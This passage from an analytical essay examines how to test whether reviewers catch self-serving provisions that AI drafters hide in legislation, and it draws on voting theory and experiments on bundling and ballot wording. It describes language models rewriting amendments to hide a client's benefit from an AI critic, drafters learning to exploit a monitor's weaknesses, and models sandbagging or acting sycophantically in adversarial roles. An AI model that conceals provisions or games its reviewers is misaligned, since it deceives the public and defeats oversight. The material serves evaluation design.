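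| Model, as both lobbyist and critic | Beneficiary identified, first draft | Beneficiary identified, third draft | Planned benefit kept, first draft | Planned benefit kept, third draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 43.1% | 23.1% | 88.9% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 44.9% | 31.2% | 87.9% | 65.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 61.1% | 35.8% | 95.8% | 87.0% |
| Qwen 72B | 83.7% | 41.3% | 96.1% | 83.5% |

A critic guessing at random would be right 25 per cent of the time with 4 candidates and 8 per cent with 12. By the third draft, Mistral 7B was within that range, so it may have been doing little better than guessing. Qwen 72B was still well above it, which means its amendments still contained clues to the beneficiary after two rounds of rewriting.

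The lobbyist could have escaped the critic simply by dropping the benefit, so the two pairs of columns need to be read together. Of Qwen 72B's third drafts, 58.7 per cent escaped identification and 16.5 per cent had lost the planned benefit. Even if every draft that lost the benefit also escaped, at least 42 per cent escaped and kept it. Only 16 per cent of its first drafts escaped, with or without the benefit, so revision made Qwen 72B a much more effective lobbyist.

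The smallest Qwen model is a different case because its identification rate fell by 14 points, but the share of its drafts that kept the benefit fell by 22. By the same arithmetic, between 43 and 55 per cent of its first drafts escaped identification with the benefit intact, compared with between 34 and 66 per cent of its third drafts. Revision may not have increased that share, since it made the amendments less noticeable but also less useful to the client.

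The measure of retained effect is also fairly crude, because the judge only decided whether an amendment captured the planned benefit. Suppose the drafter of the water bill changed the definition of "emergency" so that the administrator could renew the special powers only once, and they would last 180 days instead of indefinitely. A judge who had to answer yes or no might still say yes, because the bill extended the powers without a board vote, even though most of the harm would be gone.

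### The same lobbyist against a stronger critic

Low detection can mean that the drafter is good or that the reviewer is poor. To separate the two, Dogra and colleagues gave the smaller models' amendments to Qwen 72B, a stronger critic. Qwen 72B identified the beneficiary in 86 per cent of Qwen 7B's first drafts, compared with 45 per cent for Qwen 7B itself. But it did worse than Yi 34B on Yi 34B's own first drafts, identifying the beneficiary in 49 per cent of them compared with Yi 34B's 56 per cent.

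Using one critic for every lobbyist also makes the comparison between lobbyists fairer. With Qwen 72B as the critic, the identification rates for first drafts were 86 per cent for Qwen 7B, 75 per cent for Qwen 14B and 84 per cent for Qwen 72B, so the larger models had no clear advantage. By the third draft, the rates had fallen to 71, 48 and 41 per cent. The larger models' advantage came mostly from using feedback better, so a test that collected only first drafts would not have shown it.

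The rates also depend on what counts as identification. If the critic gets credit whenever the real beneficiary is among its top two choices, Mistral 7B's success on its own third drafts rises from 23 to 44 per cent. Random guessing would also succeed twice as often, so the increase does not necessarily show better detection.

### What the ten human evaluators did

Ten people checked a sample of 100 of Qwen 72B's runs. Nine assessed 15 runs each and the tenth assessed 10, with some overlap so that the researchers could compare answers. They judged that 90.4 per cent of first drafts and 81.4 per cent of second drafts would produce the planned benefit. The automated judge's figures were 91.0 and 84.8 per cent. The human evaluators also considered 82.6 per cent of the planned benefits substantial, meaning large enough to raise the company's profits or give it a real advantage.

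These checks make the figures on retained effect more believable, at least on average, although the evaluators agreed with one another only 75.3 per cent of the time on the runs they shared. All ten evaluators saw the planned benefit and judged whether the amendment would deliver it, so none of them tried to detect a hidden provision. The study's identification rates are all for AI critics, and Dogra and colleagues say that future work must find out whether such agents can deceive people.

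### From the critic to a panel

The critic had an easier job in several ways than a panel of residents would. The researchers told it that a beneficiary existed and gave it a short list of suspects, with a description of each company's business. When they gave Qwen 14B only the companies' names, its identification rate on a tenth of the data fell from 62 to 50 per cent. The critic also received the amendment itself, whereas the residents would have to find the suspicious passage with no warning that it existed.

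Every amendment had a hidden beneficiary, and the critic's ranking would have put some company first even for an innocent amendment, so the study gives no false alarm rate. A critic might also name the right company only because the original bill affects that company most. Asking it to rank the companies using the unamended bill would show how often it can name the right one without seeing the amendment.

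Identifying a beneficiary also doesn't by itself give a reviewer a reason to reject the bill, since many good laws help particular companies. The evaluators judged how much the company would gain, not whether anyone else would lose. Conversely, a resident could see that the definition of "emergency" gives the administrator too much power without knowing which contractor would profit.

All the models also date from 2023 and early 2024, and today's models are far more capable. A newer lobbyist would probably write better disguises, but a newer critic would probably also be better at seeing through them, so it is hard to predict how the identification rate would change. A panel of people without AI help would face the better disguises without a comparable improvement in its ability to detect them.

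The researchers also compared states. Among the ten states whose bills showed the largest falls in identification, they name six that rank between 35th and 49th on the Squire Index, which measures how much time, pay and other resources a state gives its legislators. The simulation can't show that legislatures with fewer resources are easier to deceive, because no legislators took part and an AI critic has the same resources whichever state a bill comes from. If the pattern is more than chance, it must come from differences in the bills themselves. Poorly resourced legislatures could still plausibly be easier to deceive. Schneier on Security describes a study in which legislators borrowed more text from others when their legislatures had fewer resources.

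### When a high detection rate means little

If a panel catches 90 per cent of the provisions an AI system has planted, the panel may be excellent, or the system may be bad at hiding them. Even a capable system may have refused the task or made little effort. The detection rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, and only an excellent panel would give the public much protection from a determined drafter, so experimenters have to test the drafter as well as the reviewers. AI control evaluations assume that the adversary is doing its best to get past the monitors, and experimenters who want to know how safe a panel is should require the same effort from their drafter.

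A simple check is to run the experiment without telling the drafter to conceal anything. Dogra and colleagues did this with Qwen 14B on a tenth of their data. The critic identified 78 per cent of beneficiaries when the lobbyist was not told to hide the benefit and 62 per cent when it was. The 16-point difference shows that the lobbyist followed the instruction to hide the benefit and had some success. Other changes to the wording or order of the instructions moved the rate by no more than four points, roughly the size of the sampling error, so the result does not seem to depend on a particular phrasing.

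The 78 per cent figure also means that the critic missed about a fifth of the beneficiaries when nobody had asked the lobbyist to hide them. If a panel misses 40 per cent of disguised provisions and 35 per cent of undisguised ones, the disguise explains few of the misses. Testers could also show one panel a bill that states the harmful effect outright, for example by saying on page 31 that the administrator may renew the powers for as long as she likes. If that panel approves the bill too, concealment is not the main reason such bills pass.

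The instructions given to a language model can affect how easily persuasion in its writing is detected. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, compared persuasive texts by people and by language models in six European languages. Automatic detectors sometimes spotted overt persuasion more easily in the models' texts than in the human ones, but they consistently did worse when the models wrote subtly. An experimenter who collected only the overt texts might have concluded that AI persuasion is easy to detect. The study tested software rather than people, and persuasion differs from a hidden provision because a definition can change what a law does without persuading anyone.

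### Comparing AI with skilled human drafters

The baseline shows that a model can hide a benefit better when it tries, but not whether it hides it well by professional standards. To test this, experienced legislative lawyers or former lobbyists could plant a provision with the same purpose in the same bill, and similar panels could review both versions. If residents caught 80 per cent of the AI system's provisions but only 30 per cent of the lawyers', the 80 per cent would be a poor guide to their chances against a skilled opponent. The lawyers would need a fair amount of time and a reward for succeeding, since otherwise they too might hide the provision less well than they could.

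Real lobbying provides examples of what professionals can do, but no ready-made measure of how well they hide provisions. The University of Exeter's *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians* describes how interest groups got apparently innocuous phrases into committee amendments. Campaign contributions raised the predicted probability that a group would get an amendment it wanted from 7 to 26 per cent. They mattered more at the amendment stage than in public votes and floor debates, and more when legislators had no strong preference of their own. So an amendment's adoption does not show that clever wording deceived anyone. The amendment may have succeeded because of money, because few people were watching, or because nobody cared much about the subject.

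### Whether more effort would have helped

An experiment should give the drafter enough attempts for its results to level off. When Qwen 7B drafted against its own critic, the identification rate fell by 11.7 points with the second draft and by only 2.0 with the third, so the drafter was probably near its limit. With Qwen 14B as the drafter, the rate fell by 18.2 points and then by 7.1, which suggests that the model could have improved further.

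If each further round had brought Qwen 14B about 39 per cent of the previous round's gain, as the last one did (7.1/18.2), its identification rate would have levelled off at about 31 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent after three drafts. Three points are too few for a forecast, but the calculation shows why a rate measured after a fixed number of drafts may be too high. Testers should also track the share of drafts that keep the benefit in each round, because a drafter that has run out of better disguises may start to give up the benefit.

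More drafts help only if the drafter gets useful feedback. In this study the feedback came from an AI critic, and a lobbyist could learn to exploit that critic's weaknesses without getting better at deceiving people. Testers can check this by giving a human panel both the first draft and the final one. If the AI critic catches the hidden provision far less often in final drafts than in first drafts, but people catch it just as often in both, the drafter has only learned to get past the critic.

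### Models that refuse or hold back

A commercial AI model may refuse to write a deceptive law, since developers train their models to avoid causing harm. Refusals are easy to count, but it is harder to notice when a model accepts the task and then writes an honest clause, or a deceptive one too clumsy to fool anyone. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

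Ricaud and Galushko found a related problem in their simulated assemblies, where one character, the "Hegemon", was supposed to work against the others. In two of the six model families, it voted for every provision. Its opening proposals already read like those of the cooperative characters, so the others had not persuaded it to cooperate. In another family, the Hegemon voted against 94 per cent of provisions. Someone who tested only the first two families might have concluded that an assembly can easily withstand an adversary, even though those tests had not included one.

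The researchers attribute these failures to sycophancy, a tendency to be too agreeable, rather than to a deliberate attempt to score badly. One of the two families was Mistral, whose older models had worked hard to deceive the critic in the lobbying study. The two results do not conflict, because the versions and tasks were different, but they suggest that seeing a model play an adversary in one experiment is weak evidence that it will do so in another.

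Even the Hegemons that fought hard had no measurable effect on the themes of the finished constitutions. A character with one vote among six could not block anything the others wanted. The drafter of the water bill has far more power because it writes the whole text, so the assemblies' resistance to a hostile member is no evidence that a panel could resist a hostile drafter.

Testers can check whether a model is holding back by giving it a harmless task that needs the same skill, such as planting a provision that favours an imaginary company in a bill for an imaginary town. A model that does this well but plants harmful provisions badly is probably holding back. Testers can also run several models and report the detection rate for the one that hides provisions best, because an attacker could choose that model too.

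The way testers count failed attempts to plant a provision can greatly change the detection rate. In a hypothetical test, an AI system receives 100 requests to plant a provision. It refuses or writes something harmless in 40 cases, and reviewers catch 30 of the 60 real provisions. Excluding the 40 failures gives a detection rate of 50 per cent. Counting them as successes for the reviewers raises the rate to 70 per cent, and counting them as misses, because the reviewers flagged nothing, lowers it to 30 per cent. Only the 50 per cent figure measures the reviewers' ability, because the 40 failures reflect the drafter's behaviour, and another model or request might produce far fewer.

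### Flaws that nobody planted

AI drafters also make mistakes and introduce slants that nobody asked for. The simulated assemblies wrote 86 clauses about when someone may shut down an AI agent, but only 18 said who may do it. Twenty-seven demanded due process or some form of adjudication without naming anyone to provide it, and most of the 86 offered no remedy if someone broke the rule. Ricaud and Galushko concede that the debate format may have left little room for such details. They conclude that AI systems can help people draft laws but still depend on human legal reasoning.

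A dishonest drafter could exploit gaps like these. If AI-written bills often fail to say who enforces a rule, reviewers will get used to the omission and may not suspect a deliberate one. A reviewer who objects to an accidental gap has found a real defect, but a test that counts only planted provisions as correct answers would record a false alarm. Testers should therefore have a lawyer search the supposedly clean bills for defects before any panel sees them.

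The choice of model can also tilt a document without any deception. In the assemblies, half of the Z-AI family's clauses concerned freedom of thought and expression for AI agents, compared with 12 per cent of GPT-OSS's. Similarly, The Next Web's *AI writing tools can subtly steer public opinion, Oxford study finds* (2026) reports that when researchers asked language models to edit people's social media posts on contested topics, the edits shifted the posts' positions even when the models were instructed not to do so.

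A post is much shorter than a bill and has no legal effect, so the shift may differ in size for bills. But an AI-written bill may be slanted even if nobody told the model to favour anyone. If different models write the doctored and clean bills, residents may reject the doctored one for its general slant without noticing the planted clause. Testers can rule out that explanation by using the same model for both bills and keeping every word outside the planted clause identical.

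## Votes on bundles and on single clauses

A panel can find a harmful clause, understand it and still approve the bill that contains it. Suppose the repairs, the hardship fund and the drought plan in the water bill are together worth +10 to one resident, while the definition of "emergency" is worth −6 to her. (All values and percentages for the water bill in this section are invented.) The whole bill is worth +4 to her, so she votes for it, although she would vote against the definition on its own. She would much prefer the bill without the definition, but that version is not up for a vote.

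Hiding the definition doesn't change her vote, because she would approve the bill even if she understood the definition. Concealing a clause matters only when the clause harms her more than the rest of the bill benefits her. If the definition were worth −12 to her, the bill would be worth −2, and she would reject it if she understood the definition. In a test that plants a mild clause, residents may therefore vote the same way whether or not they know about the clause, even if it was very well hidden.

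A drafter also doesn't need every resident's vote. If seven votes out of twelve are enough, a clause can take 6 from each of seven residents and 30 from each of the other five. The seven still gain 4 each from the bill and pass it, while the other five lose 20 each.

### The power to make the only offer

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much someone can gain by controlling what voters vote on. In their model, an "agenda setter", such as a school superintendent, wants the largest possible budget and proposes one that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level fixed by law. The setter therefore proposes the largest budget that a majority prefers to that level.

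Suppose the deciding voter wants the water authority to spend $100 per household on repairs, and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If rejection would leave spending at $80, she will accept anything up to $120, because $120 is no further from her ideal than $80. If rejection would leave it at $40, she will accept up to $160, and if it would leave nothing, up to $200. In general, if her ideal is m and the fallback is a lower amount q, the setter can get up to 2m − q, so the setter can get more when the fallback is worse. Romer and Rosenthal prove a more general version that does not require voters to dislike overspending and underspending equally.

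One of their examples is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis suggests that if a new bridge is worth building at all, its best size does not depend on the state of the old one. But a department that wants to spend as much as possible can get a more expensive bridge approved when the old one is worse. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority will approve a new one that every voter considers too expensive.

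In this model, a law that expires unless someone renews it can lead voters to accept a worse bill, because rejecting the bill may leave them with no law, although such expiry dates are meant to restrain officials. Suppose the town's existing emergency law is about to lapse, and having no drought powers would be worth −8 to the resident. She would then approve the bill even with the −12 definition, because the whole bill is worth −2 to her, which is better than −8. Romer and Rosenthal similarly warn that making agencies justify their whole budget from zero could increase the agencies' power over spending that most legislators want to keep.

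They assume that voters know exactly what they are voting on, so the setter's advantage does not depend on deception. They also assume that the setter knows what voters want and cannot change the fallback. A real drafter may know less about voters but have some control over the fallback, for example by waiting for a drought before submitting the bill. The model covers a single vote on one quantity, with no deals between voters. Their follow-up, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), also considers uncertain turnout and a series of elections.

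Romer and Rosenthal proposed testing the model on school budgets in Oregon. The state let each district raise an amount without a vote, based on its 1916 spending and increased by 6 per cent a year. Districts that had spent little in 1916 therefore had a low fallback decades later, which their current officials could not control. Under the model, these districts should spend more than otherwise similar ones, whereas the fallback should make no difference if rival proposals compete for votes. The test was still under way when the 1978 paper appeared.

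Real voters may be less compliant than those in the model, who approve any proposal that leaves them no worse off. In the ultimatum game, a common laboratory experiment, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. People often refuse small shares, even though accepting would leave them better off. Residents might likewise reject the water bill if they felt that the drafter was exploiting them.

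Rejection is also more attractive if a better bill may follow. If the status quo is worth 0 and delay does no harm, the resident should reject the +4 bill whenever she thinks the chance of getting the +10 version instead is above 40 per cent. House members had to make a similar judgement in 2025 about the package containing the $500,000 clause.

But more rounds of voting do not necessarily help the voters. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, study a setter who can make successive proposals, adapting each to the result of the last vote. They prove that, under a condition that holds in many settings, the setter gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial status quo.

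A small example shows how successive majorities can give away what they have. Three residents hold 4 tokens each and decide by majority vote:

| Proposal | Resident A | Resident B | Resident C | Setter | Who gains and votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | |
| First | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | A and B |
| Second | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 | A and C |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | B and C |

After three votes the setter has 9 of the 12 tokens, and every resident is worse off than at the start. These residents are short-sighted, but the setter also gets what she wants in Ali and colleagues' model, where voters look ahead.

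### Four versions of one bill

To find out whether a clause passed because reviewers missed it or because they accepted it for the sake of the rest, experimenters can divide residents at random into four groups. One group votes on the main measure alone and another on the clause alone, stated plainly. The other two groups vote on the whole bundle, but only one of them is told what the clause does. Here are possible results from two invented towns:

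| Version | Approval in Eastwick | Approval in Westwick |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure alone | 80% | 80% |
| Clause alone | 20% | 20% |
| Bundle, clause disclosed | 35% | 72% |
| Bundle, clause hidden | 75% | 75% |

The difference between the hidden and disclosed bundles measures the effect of concealment, which is 40 points in Eastwick but only 3 in Westwick. The difference between the disclosed bundle and the clause alone measures the effect of bundling, which is 15 points in Eastwick and 52 in Westwick. In both towns, the two effects add up to the 55-point difference between the hidden bundle and the clause alone.

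An experiment that used only the hidden bundle would show 75 per cent approval in both towns and would not reveal this difference. Telling Eastwick's voters about the clause would defeat the bill. In Westwick the bill would pass anyway, so voters there need a way to reject the clause without losing the rest of the bill.

Interpreting the rejections also requires a vote on the main measure alone. In both towns, adding the hidden clause lowers approval from 80 to 75 per cent. Fully disclosing the clause lowers approval from the same 80 per cent by 45 points in Eastwick and by 8 in Westwick. If residents who find the clause themselves react like those who are told about it, about one in nine found it in Eastwick and about five in eight in Westwick. The same 5-point fall can therefore reflect very different detection rates.

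The two bundles must have identical text, since a clearer definition on page 3 would change the bill as well as reveal its effect. Experimenters can attach a short notice to one version, explaining that the administrator could renew her powers indefinitely without a board vote. Any notice might make residents suspicious, so the other version should have a notice of the same length about a harmless clause. Each resident should see only one version, because someone who has read the warning would remember it when voting on the other.

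### Experiments that vary the parts of a package

Political scientists have tested how people react to packages that openly include unwelcome parts. Many use conjoint experiments, in which people compare packages with randomly chosen parts. Because the parts vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one raises or lowers support on average.

In 2015, Häusermann, Kurer and Traber had 1,873 Swiss citizens each compare five pairs of packages for a real Swiss pension reform, drawn from 486 possible combinations (*The Politics of Trade-Offs*, 2018). Participants chose the better package in each pair and said how likely they would be to support each one in a referendum. The setting was realistic because Swiss voters had voted on pension reform seven times in the previous 25 years.

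When asked separately, about 60 per cent of the participants said that lower pensions were unacceptable. Cuts to workplace pensions reduced support for a package by 5 to 10 percentage points, while opening those pensions to more low earners and part-time workers added almost 5 points. Packages that saved a lot and offered little or nothing in return hardly ever won a majority, but many with moderate savings did.

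About 30.2 per cent of the packages that included the pension cuts still won majority support among left-wing voters who had explicitly rejected those cuts. Among women who had rejected the cuts, the figure was 25.5 per cent. So people do approve packages containing something they have called unacceptable, although both groups turned down most of the packages with cuts. Some of those packages contained other unwelcome changes, so the cuts may not always have been the reason for the rejection.

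Raising women's retirement age from 64 to 65, an apparent sacrifice, increased support, perhaps because voters saw matching men's retirement age as a step towards equality. Experimenters can also wrongly assume that a planted clause is unpopular, which is another reason to have one group vote on it alone.

The Swiss results are also easier to get in a survey than in a real vote. Swissinfo's *Pension reform in Switzerland*, which includes an interview with Häusermann, reported that all major attempts at reform since 2003 had failed. In a real campaign, unlike in a survey, opponents have time to attack the worst part of a package.

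*Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2020) reports similar experiments with 2,476 Americans in 2019. Adding a social programme, such as affordable housing or a $15 minimum wage, made people 7 to 11 points more likely to choose a climate package. Economic programmes added 6 to 12 points, with a job guarantee adding the most. Household costs had the largest effect. Compared with an extra $10 a month on energy bills, an extra $35 reduced support by 12 points and an extra $55 reduced it by 21.

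On these averages, adding a job guarantee would roughly offset the popularity a package loses when its monthly cost rises from $10 to $35. But participants had to choose one of two packages. A package can gain popularity relative to its rival even if most people would still vote against it, so these figures don't measure changes in a yes-or-no vote.

Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, came closer to such a vote. In 2021 they asked 2,521 US adults, split evenly between liberals and conservatives, to rate four climate policies. One group saw each policy alone. Four other groups saw it combined with an infrastructure upgrade, economic redistribution, a social justice measure or a pause on new environmental regulations. The groups therefore saw two of the four versions needed for a hidden-provision test: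 the main measure alone and the disclosed bundle.

None of the additions increased support. Infrastructure and redistribution made no significant difference. The social justice measures lowered average support by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the pause on regulations lowered it by 0.08, about a quarter of the distance between "slightly oppose" and "slightly support". The pause lowered support among liberals and the social justice measures lowered it among conservatives, but neither raised support on the other side.

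Marshall and colleagues suggest that people may give more weight to what they dislike than to what they like, though they did not test this. If the resident in the water bill example counted every harm double, the definition would count as −12 instead of −6, and she would reject the bill despite the hardship fund. A drafter who weighted benefits and harms equally would then overestimate what the panel would tolerate.

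A package can therefore pass even if voters dislike one part of it. The disliked part usually reduces support, and whether the package still passes depends on how popular it was to begin with and whether the other parts make up for the loss. All three experiments used packages described in a few lines, and the participants' answers had no legal effect. The disliked parts were also ordinary policies. An official who can rule indefinitely without a board vote might provoke much stronger opposition, so these results are a poor basis for predicting how a panel that understood the definition on page 3 would react to it.

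### The case for separate votes

To prevent bundling, 43 American state constitutions limit each act of the legislature to one subject, according to Briffault's *The Single-Subject Rule*. Many of these rules date from the early or mid-19th century, and courts have used them in the past two decades to strike down laws on subjects including firearms, abortion and immigration. Some states apply a similar rule to ballot initiatives, the proposed laws that citizens put to a public vote.

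The argument for the single-subject rule is that voters should not have to accept one thing to get another. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describes a Florida measure that would have changed both who draws electoral districts and the standards for drawing them. A voter might want only one of those changes. The state's high court held that the measure forced an "all or nothing" vote and broke the rule. Courts also defend the rule as a way to avoid confusing voters. This matters for a review panel because every extra topic gives a drafter more places to hide a clause.

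The main difficulty is deciding what counts as one subject. Water pipes and emergency powers are different subjects if the categories are narrow, but both fall under "water" if they are broad. Briffault reports thousands of court decisions on the rule. Courts have rejected most challenges to state legislation, but he finds their decisions unpredictable.

This vagueness leaves room for judges' politics to affect their rulings. In *What's Next for the Single Subject Rule?* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011), the legal scholar Richard Hasen and the economist John Matsusaka report that judges' political preferences influence their decisions more where courts enforce the rule more aggressively. They call the effect huge but do not claim the bias is deliberate. Strict enforcement may therefore shift power from the people who write bundles to the judges who rule on them.

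Strict enforcement can also invalidate a whole law. The Federalist Society's *Citing Rule Against Log-Rolling, Oklahoma Supreme Court Overturns Comprehensive State Tort Reform* describes a decision that struck down a law making many changes to the rules for civil lawsuits. The dissenting judges objected that the majority had disregarded a clause meant to save the rest of the law if one part was struck down. They also warned that the decision gave legislators little guidance and would discourage them from passing comprehensive laws.

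### Compromises and riders

Bundles can also let people reach fair compromises. Imagine that three districts, each with one vote, are considering a new water main in the north and another in the south:

| | Northern main | Southern main | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| South | −2 | +5 | +3 |
| Hill district | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Total | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Vote | Fails 1–2 | Fails 1–2 | Passes 2–1 |

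Each main would do more good than harm, but neither can pass alone. North and South can both gain by supporting each other's project, a practice known as logrolling. A single vote on both mains also prevents either district from securing its own main and then voting against the other's. But if each main were worth only +3 to its own district, the bundle would still pass 2–1, even though the three districts together would lose 2.

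Gilbert (2006), in *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process*, argues that logrolling is not necessarily harmful. He adds that putting a compromise in one act makes politics more transparent than spreading it over several, presumably because the public can see what each side got in return. He considers riding, which attaches an unpopular provision to a popular or necessary bill, a different and more dangerous practice. The definition of "emergency" is a rider because the rest of the water bill would pass without it and the residents get nothing for accepting it.

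Votes on the four versions of the bill can help distinguish a rider from a compromise. If the main measure passes alone and the clause fails alone, the clause is probably a rider. If neither would pass alone but the bundle does, voters may have struck a deal. In Eastwick and Westwick, the main measure gets 80 per cent without the clause, so nobody needed the clause to build a majority.

Cooter and Gilbert (2010), in *A Theory of Direct Democracy and the Single Subject Rule*, propose that a ballot initiative should combine only issues that voters consider inseparable. Two issues are separable, and should get separate votes, if a voter's opinion on one does not depend on what happens to the other. For example, a resident might support the hardship fund only if a new charge pays for it, so the two may share a vote. Her opinion of the administrator's emergency powers probably does not depend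 on either. In their *Reply to Hasen and Matsusaka* (2010), Cooter and Gilbert say this approach gives courts a precise and objective test.

The test makes sense for issues that voters know about, but voters cannot judge whether a clause they have not noticed is separable from the rest. An ordinary single-subject rule would not catch the definition either, because a court could easily find that it and the emergency powers concern the same subject. Separate votes address bundling, but a panel that does not understand page 3 could still approve it in a separate vote.

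Voting on every part separately would create other problems, because a bill with ten parts has 1,024 possible outcomes and some would be unworkable, such as a hardship fund with no money. If the drafter decides how to group the parts, the definition can go in with the popular drought powers. A better arrangement might let a few residents demand a separate vote on any clause, with a lawyer checking that the bill would still work without it. The list of votes should be final before voting begins, so that the drafter cannot adapt each question to the last result, as the setter does in Ali and colleagues' model.

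## Summaries written by the drafter

Separate votes help only if the residents know what each clause does, and many will learn that from a summary. Suppose ten of the twelve residents read only the one-page summary of the water bill, while the other two read all 40 pages. The bill needs seven votes, so the ten can pass it even if the other two understand page 3, unless those two persuade them not to.

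Such a split is plausible, since about three-quarters of NameDrop's users skipped the privacy policy when they could, and a summary gives residents an acceptable reason not to read the bill. A summary can also mislead people who do read the bill, much as a reassuring comment can lead a reviewer to skip the code below it.

### Three faults in a summary

A summary can contain a false statement, stress something true in a way that misleads, or omit something important. The drafter of the water bill could commit any of the three:

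| Fault | What the summary tells residents | What they must do to discover it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | "The administrator can never hold emergency powers for more than 90 days without a board vote." | Find a case in the bill that contradicts the sentence |
| Misleading emphasis | "Emergency powers lapse after 90 days unless the board votes to extend them." | Realise that a new certificate starts another 90 days |
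| Omission | It describes the repairs, the hardship fund and the drought plan, and does not mention emergency powers. | Read the bill without any hint of where to look |

A false statement is the riskiest choice for the drafter, since anyone who works out what page 3 does can prove the summary wrong. A drafter accused of misleading emphasis can reply that every word is true. The summary that came with the bill emphasizes the board vote and omits the certificates.

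Omission is the hardest fault to define. A one-page summary of a 40-page bill has to omit about 39 of every 40 words, so leaving something out cannot be a fault in itself. *OmitEHR* (2026) looks for omissions in AI-written summaries of hospital stays. It first uses clinicians' past summaries to estimate how likely a clinician would be to include a given piece of information. It then checks whether the AI summary states that information directly, reflects it indirectly or lacks it. Information that a clinician would probably include but the summary lacks counts as a candidate omission.

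Testers could ask ten lawyers to summarise the bill independently. If eight of them mention the renewable emergency powers, a drafter's summary that omits them has a serious gap. But if the definition misleads the lawyers too, few will mention the powers and the omission will look harmless. The testers should also check the drafter's summary against the answer key.

### How much wording changes votes

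People voting on ballot measures usually see a short official description instead of the law itself. California's ballot labels can have at most 75 words. *Are Ballot Titles Biased?* (Elmendorf and Spencer, 2013) describes survey experiments in which Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan tested how much such labels matter, using a national sample of American adults. Some participants saw a measure's official label and others saw a plausible alternative. Some also saw endorsements from interest groups.

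The choice of label changed support for California's ban on same-sex marriage and a Colorado measure against abortion by eight percentage points each. Endorsements cut the effect by about half. For a San Diego school bond, the alternative label mentioned the property tax increase needed to repay the debt, but this did not change support. Perhaps people already assumed they would have to pay for the bond. If so, adding an omitted fact to a summary helps only when readers would not have guessed it.

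Other experiments found effects of similar size. Barber, Gordon and colleagues, in *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording*, randomly varied the wording of five policies on minority rights and found differences of 5 to 8 points. The wording affected the least informed people most. Hastings and Cann changed only the title of a same-sex marriage measure. According to The Journalist's Resource, about 39 per cent voted for it under "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry" and slightly more than half under "Protect Marriage".

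A change of eight points amounts to about one vote on a panel of twelve, which can decide whether a bill passes. If each resident independently had a 50 per cent chance of voting yes, the bill would get the seven votes it needs to pass about 39 per cent of the time. At 58 per cent, it would pass about 61 per cent of the time.

The effect may be smaller outside a survey, because real campaigns give voters other sources of information. In 2008, California's ban on same-sex marriage went to the ballot as Proposition 8, under a title that began "Eliminates Right of Same-sex Couples to Marry". Its backers had fought that wording in court, and it still passed with 52.24 per cent of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 8, Same-Sex Marriage Ban Initiative (2008)*. Residents on a panel would hear no campaign unless the organisers arranged one. They would also be judging an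 unfamiliar clause, whereas most Californians already had a view on same-sex marriage.

### Clear notices that made little difference

Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested whether clear wording protects readers, using a survey about risky sexual behaviour. They falsely told participants that the survey supported research into treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Participants saw one of six versions of the same privacy notice, which differed in how far they used recommended techniques such as clear titles, concrete examples and readable type. A control group saw a blank screen.

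The techniques had little or no effect on what people understood, what rights they expected to have, or how much they were willing to disclose. At the conference described in the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, Chilton said the clearest notice warned people that the researchers would sell their data and give it to insurers. He said people were very pleased with this policy, and that those who had seen a blank screen were also satisfied.

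Many participants may have ignored the notice, whereas voters cannot easily ignore the label beside the box they tick. In another experiment presented at the same conference, Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler asked 1,441 Americans to read extracts from Facebook's and Google's privacy policies, some vague and some explicit. There was evidence that people read the extracts closely, so inattention does not explain why the level of detail made no measurable difference to their views. Strahilevitz's explanation is that lay people interpret a policy partly through their experience of what companies do. Similarly, a resident who assumes that any public authority must answer to its board could read an accurate summary of page 3 without taking in that this one need not.

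### When the text contradicts the promise

Consumers sometimes discover that a contract contradicts what the seller told them. In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019) studied how people react. In one scenario, a car dealer promises a customer financing with no fees. The customer signs without reading the contract, which imposes a $2.99 fee on every payment.

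They put this case to 57 lay people and 57 students and graduates of Harvard and Yale law schools. Eighty-four per cent of the lay people expected a court to make the customer pay, compared with 51 per cent of the legally trained group. Only 32 per cent of the lay people thought that would be fair. Most of the lay people therefore believed the contract was binding even though the result seemed unjust.

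In the next study, 100 people said what they would do in the customer's place. The dealer told the same lie whether or not the contract mentioned the fee. When the contract mentioned it, 73 per cent would just pay and 10 per cent would take legal action, compared with 15 per cent and 57 per cent when it did not. In a third study, with 151 people, the seller's lie made no significant difference to how bound they thought the customer was, as long as the contract disclosed the fee.

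Participants were answering questions about imaginary purchases, and Furth-Matzkin and Sommers suspect that they overstated how readily they would complain. Even so, the results suggest that residents who discover page 3 after the vote may blame themselves for not reading it and let the matter drop. Their belief that the text binds them would also be more accurate than the customer's, because American law often lets buyers escape a contract that a seller obtained by lying, but courts generally apply a law as enacted, even if its summary was misleading.

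### What AI summaries leave out

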